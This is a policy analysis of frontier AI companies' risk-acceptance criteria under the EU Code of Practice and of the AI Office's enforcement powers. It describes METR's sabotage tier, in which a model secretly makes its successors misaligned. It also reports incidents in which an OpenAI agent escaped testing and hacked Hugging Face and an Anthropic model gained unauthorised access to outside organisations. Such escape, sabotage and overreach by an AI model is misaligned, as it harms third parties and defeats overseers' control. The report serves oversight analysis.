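In their published safety policies, the leading signatories mostly accept a model's risk if the model is below a certain level of ability or has the safeguards the company considers right for its level. They describe these levels mainly in words, though xAI uses numerical test scores. None of the policies compared here sets a maximum probability of harm. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand a provider's reasons for its criteria, but it is not publicly known to have objected to any provider's criteria.

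### Who signed and who did not

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Seven of them come from signatories:

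| | On METR's list | Not on METR's list |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |
| Not signed | G42, Magic, Meta, Naver, NVIDIA | Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, among others |

Meta openly declined to sign. The other companies in the bottom row simply do not appear among the signatories.

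The fifteen signatories without a listed policy are not necessarily breaking the Code. The safety chapter is meant for models with systemic risk, but a company without such a model may still sign it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The list of signatories doesn't show which companies have such models, so an outsider can't tell which ones ought to have acceptance criteria.

The Frameworks that the Code requires are also separate from the published policies. When Anthropic signed the Code, it expected those Frameworks to "build upon" its Responsible Scaling Policy, which predates the Code. But the company covers legal requirements that go beyond this policy in separate documents, and it has published a compliance framework for California's SB-53. The AI Office receives each signatory's Framework, while the public gets at most a summary. A published policy shows how a company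 thinks about acceptable risk, but the company may have given the AI Office different criteria.

### The rules in the published policies

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared five companies' policies with Measure 4.1. The table below uses that comparison for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, whose rules may have changed since. For Anthropic, it uses the company's July 2026 policy.

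| Company and version | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control and automated AI research | Form of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential | Model could replace all of the company's researchers at up to five times their cost, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Capability levels, then a verbal judgment of risks against benefits |
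| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" if the model increases existing routes to severe harm, "Critical" if it opens new ones | The same two levels for AI research, with a more quantitative baseline for "Critical" | Capability levels, mostly in words |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Model gives enough "uplift" to lead to severe harm | Model substantially speeds up AI progress or can do a research team's work | Capability levels in words |
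| xAI, August 2025 | Model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | Model is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty | Numbers, as test scores |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind call for more safeguards or a halt when a model reaches a given level. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI had not explained how it chose its levels, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had clearly linked its levels to particular tests. Anthropic had admitted in its 2025 policy that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold".

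Of the providers' rules, Anthropic's current one relies most openly on judgment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether and why it believes the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. Anthropic also writes that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A Framework with the same gap would have trouble meeting the Code's requirement for measurable tiers.

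The policy's thresholds don't cover cyber offence or harmful manipulation, although the Code requires tiers for both. The Californian framework includes cyber offence and sorts models into tiers.

xAI's limits are easy to check, but they measure how a model behaves, which is different from what it can do. A model that knows nothing about pathogens and one that knows a great deal but refuses 96% of restricted questions would both pass the biological test. Under the Code, tiers must be based at least on capabilities, so these two numbers would probably not be enough by themselves. The honesty limit is also very loose, since a model that lies in 49% of the test's cases would meet it. The institute notes that xAI ties neither number to a scenario of harm or to a particular safeguard.

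Meta's July 2025 policy had the plainest instructions of the five, although Meta refused to sign the Code. A model that would significantly help towards a catastrophe, but not uniquely enable one, was classed as "do not release". If a model could uniquely enable a complete catastrophic scenario, Meta was to stop development. The word "uniquely" left a large gap, because a model might avoid the strictest level if a rival's model offered the same help.

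### METR's example of a Framework

METR has written a model text that any provider can copy. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter and fills in most of the tiers:

- **Cyber offence:** with 50% reliability, the model solves hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.
- **Biological and chemical weapons:** the model significantly raises a non-expert's chance of success with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people.
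- **Automated AI research:** with 50% reliability, the model completes machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or it more than doubles researchers' speed.
- **Sabotage:** the model could undermine the company's own safety work, for example by secretly making its successors misaligned.

For harmful manipulation, METR left a note that the provider should define a measurable tier.

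Each tier has required safeguards. Before releasing a model that reaches the biological tier, for instance, a company must check the identity of users who want its advanced biological abilities. It must also verify that thousands of hours of attempted attacks have not revealed a general way around the safeguards.

These tiers contain more figures than most companies' policies, but none for the probability of harm. "More than 100 deaths" describes severity, and only the word "significantly" indicates likelihood. METR makes the biological tier measurable by presuming that a model has reached it if its test scores resemble those of three 2025 models whose developers had already taken extra precautions. This is practical, but it bases the threshold on those companies' own judgment. After assessing the tiers and safeguards, the provider proceeds only if it considers the risk acceptable, as in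 the Code itself.

METR does not recommend the text as a safety standard. In the November 2025 version, METR added that the text was neither state of the art nor enough to make the risks acceptable. It also warned that the text might not fully comply with the Code. METR knows the subject well and followed the chapter's structure closely, but still doubted that the result would be safe enough.

### Anthropic's changes since signing

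The largest known change to a signatory's published criteria came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of ability.

| | When Anthropic signed the Code | Since February 2026 |
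|---|---|---|
| When it may release a model | The model is well short of the thresholds, or has the required safeguards | The company judges that benefits justify the risks |
| If the safeguards are not ready | Reduce the interim risk "to acceptable levels" | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Do competitors matter? | No | Yes |

The quotation in the table comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the version in force when the company signed.

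Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because of a collective action problem. It argued that if one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the world might be less safe. The policy now recommends safeguards for the whole industry, but Anthropic adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, and Anthropic can't yet match their safeguards. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind. In other cases, Anthropic would "strongly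 consider" a pause but has not committed to one.

Advocates of a public limit worry about this competitive pressure. Anthropic's argument is reasonable, because a pause by one company may achieve little. But it also means that the company's restraint weakens when a rival is less cautious.

The rewrite also made some requirements stricter. If the case for proceeding depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk, the board and an independent trust must approve it. Anthropic must also acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms in its Risk Reports, even if its own contribution is small. Anthropic (2026) says in its announcements that these reports "quantify risk", although the policy doesn't require numerical estimates.

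Four smaller revisions had followed by 8 July, and three of them changed or clarified a threshold. The threshold for automated AI research shows how much can depend on a definition. Suppose AI progress normally amounts to a ninefold gain per year, from three times as much computing power used three times as efficiently. Doubling the pace means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain. In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were only keeping progress at its old pace, even if progress would have been far slower without them. The change fits the company's aim of catching the start of runaway self-improvement, but it also means that a company whose research depends heavily on AI could stay below the threshold.

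Google DeepMind, by contrast, added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its published criteria in September 2025, two months after the Code had named this as a risk that every signatory must assess. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one.

### What the Code demands when a Framework changes

Under Measure 1.3, a provider that updates its Framework must record in a changelog what it changed and why. It must also reassess the Framework at least once a year, and earlier if a material change could undermine it. METR's template includes this duty to reassess. The AI Office receives each update.

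Anthropic's policy has its own changelog, and the entries vary widely in how much they explain. The July 2026 entry explains five changes in turn, some of them in detail. The entry for the February rewrite has two sentences and a link to the company's announcement, which explains its reasoning.

Measure 1.3 requires a provider to give a reason for changing its Framework, and "our competitors may not follow" meets that requirement. If a provider made the same change, the AI Office would have to find grounds to object elsewhere in the Code, most likely in Measure 4.2. That measure prohibits a provider from proceeding with a model whose risks it has found unacceptable, whatever its competitors do. The provider might avoid this prohibition by writing that the risk is acceptable because rivals' models already create most of it. The chapter doesn't clearly rule this out, so the outcome could depend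 on how the provider words its criterion.

### What the AI Office can demand

The powers that took effect on 2 August 2026 legally belong to the Commission, which uses them through the AI Office. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure:

- **Information.** The Commission can demand documents and explanations, and doesn't have to open formal proceedings first.
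- **Access to the model.** It can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and the systems that run it. It can have at least as much access as the provider's own staff, and can order the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.
- **Outside experts.** It can appoint experts to test a model, after considering any contract they have had with a provider in at least the previous twelve months.
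- **Urgent measures.** If there is a risk of serious harm, it can keep a model off the market on the basis of a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the law.
- **Fines.** It must give the provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, and it generally has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine.

With this kind of access, evaluators could do much more than read a Model Report. They could examine a model without its safeguards, look for abilities the provider's testers missed, and check whether a filter works as well as the provider claims.

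The Commission can also act on alerts from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise it on general-purpose models. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, which may lead to information requests or an evaluation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Some panel members work in civil society, according to the European Commission. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

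Staffing may be the tighter constraint. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety shortly before the powers took effect. The Code's chairs had asked for 100 in the safety unit alone. The office is also still developing its methods. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission sought experts for a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk.

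### Whether it can reject a criterion as too lax

The AI Office can probably challenge an absurd criterion in law. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the AI Act, and the requirement that criteria be "appropriate" would give the Commission a strong case.

Ordinary disagreements are much harder. In the earlier example, signatory A tolerated four times as much risk as B and released a model that B held back. The AI Office can read both Frameworks, so it may be the only body that notices the difference. It could argue that B's stricter rule shows what the state of the art is. A could reply that B's caution doesn't make its method more advanced, and that nothing in the Act makes B's level the right one. The Commission would have to defend its choice of level, possibly before the EU's courts, without a figure to cite.

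It would be easier to show that A had broken its own rule. A requires its filter to stop at least 80% of the added attacks and estimates that it stops 90%. If the AI Office tests the filter and finds that it stops only 70%, A's decision fails by A's own standard, and nobody has to decide how much risk society should accept.

The AI Office can test whether a provider has met a precise criterion, but it would have difficulty showing a breach by a provider that promised only to weigh risks against benefits. Companies that expect strict enforcement may therefore prefer vague criteria, at least where the Code allows them.

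The Commission can also act on a model without changing the provider's criterion. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can require mitigation if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the Union, and it can restrict or recall a model where necessary. With each such decision, the Commission would in effect set a limit on acceptable risk for one model. A series of decisions might slowly produce a common standard, though an incomplete one. No published decision has yet tested any of this.

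### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

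Two incidents from that summer have since drawn most of the attention. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the first to report, in October, that the Commission was investigating both. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

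On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing both companies' replies.

The Commission's Henna Virkkunen named security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models as subjects of the requests. Acceptance criteria do not seem to be the main issue. The questions on Article 55 may have gone further, but nobody has reported that the Commission challenged the level of risk either company accepts.

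The criteria could still become relevant. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Loss of control is one of the four risks for which signatories need tiers, and if a model breaks out of a test and hacks third parties, that is important evidence about which tier it belongs in. The Commission could ask whether each company considered such an escape before the test, and why it found the remaining risk acceptable.

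The Commission would first have to show that the Act applies. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so legal experts have questioned whether the Commission can act. If they are right, the first major case under these rules may be about the Act's scope and leave open how strict a provider's criteria must be.

### How a number could still enter the rules

The AI Office could publish guidance that describes an unacceptable level of risk, perhaps beginning with cyber offence. Such guidance would not bind signatories directly, because the clause in the second draft that would have made them follow it was removed. Ignoring it would still be risky for a provider, since the AI Office can investigate providers. No guidance with a numerical limit is publicly known. Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to make their application of the Code more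 consistent. The taskforce could develop a common scale, but advocacy groups have no obvious place in it.

A revised Code could also contain a limit, though companies could again refuse to sign it. The chairs suggested a two-year review schedule, which would put the first review around July 2027. The Commission cannot currently replace the Code with common rules under Article 56, because it and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that the present Code is adequate.

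A limit in a harmonised standard would carry more legal weight than one in the Code. No such standard for systemic risk seems to be in place yet, and the Commission still presents the Code as the main way to show compliance. If such a standard appears, the AI Office is expected under Article 56 to encourage changes to the Code in light of it, so a numerical limit in the standard could later be added to the Code.

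An investigation might produce a number sooner. A provider under investigation can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and reopen a closed case if the provider breaks them. For example, a company could promise to keep a model off the market unless its filter stops 95% of attempted misuse. That promise would bind only one company and would not set a limit on the probability of harm, but the AI Office could cite the figure in the next case.

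There is little sign of a renewed public campaign for a common numerical limit since the enforcement powers took effect. One of the clearest recent calls for outsiders to judge acceptable risk comes from Anthropic, a signatory of the Code. Anthropic writes in its 2026 policy that third parties should probably decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety, and whether that case is good enough. It wants this to cover every relevant developer and wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence, but it doesn't ask for a numerical limit. The proposal would need more than the Code, because Meta and the large Chinese developers have not signed it.
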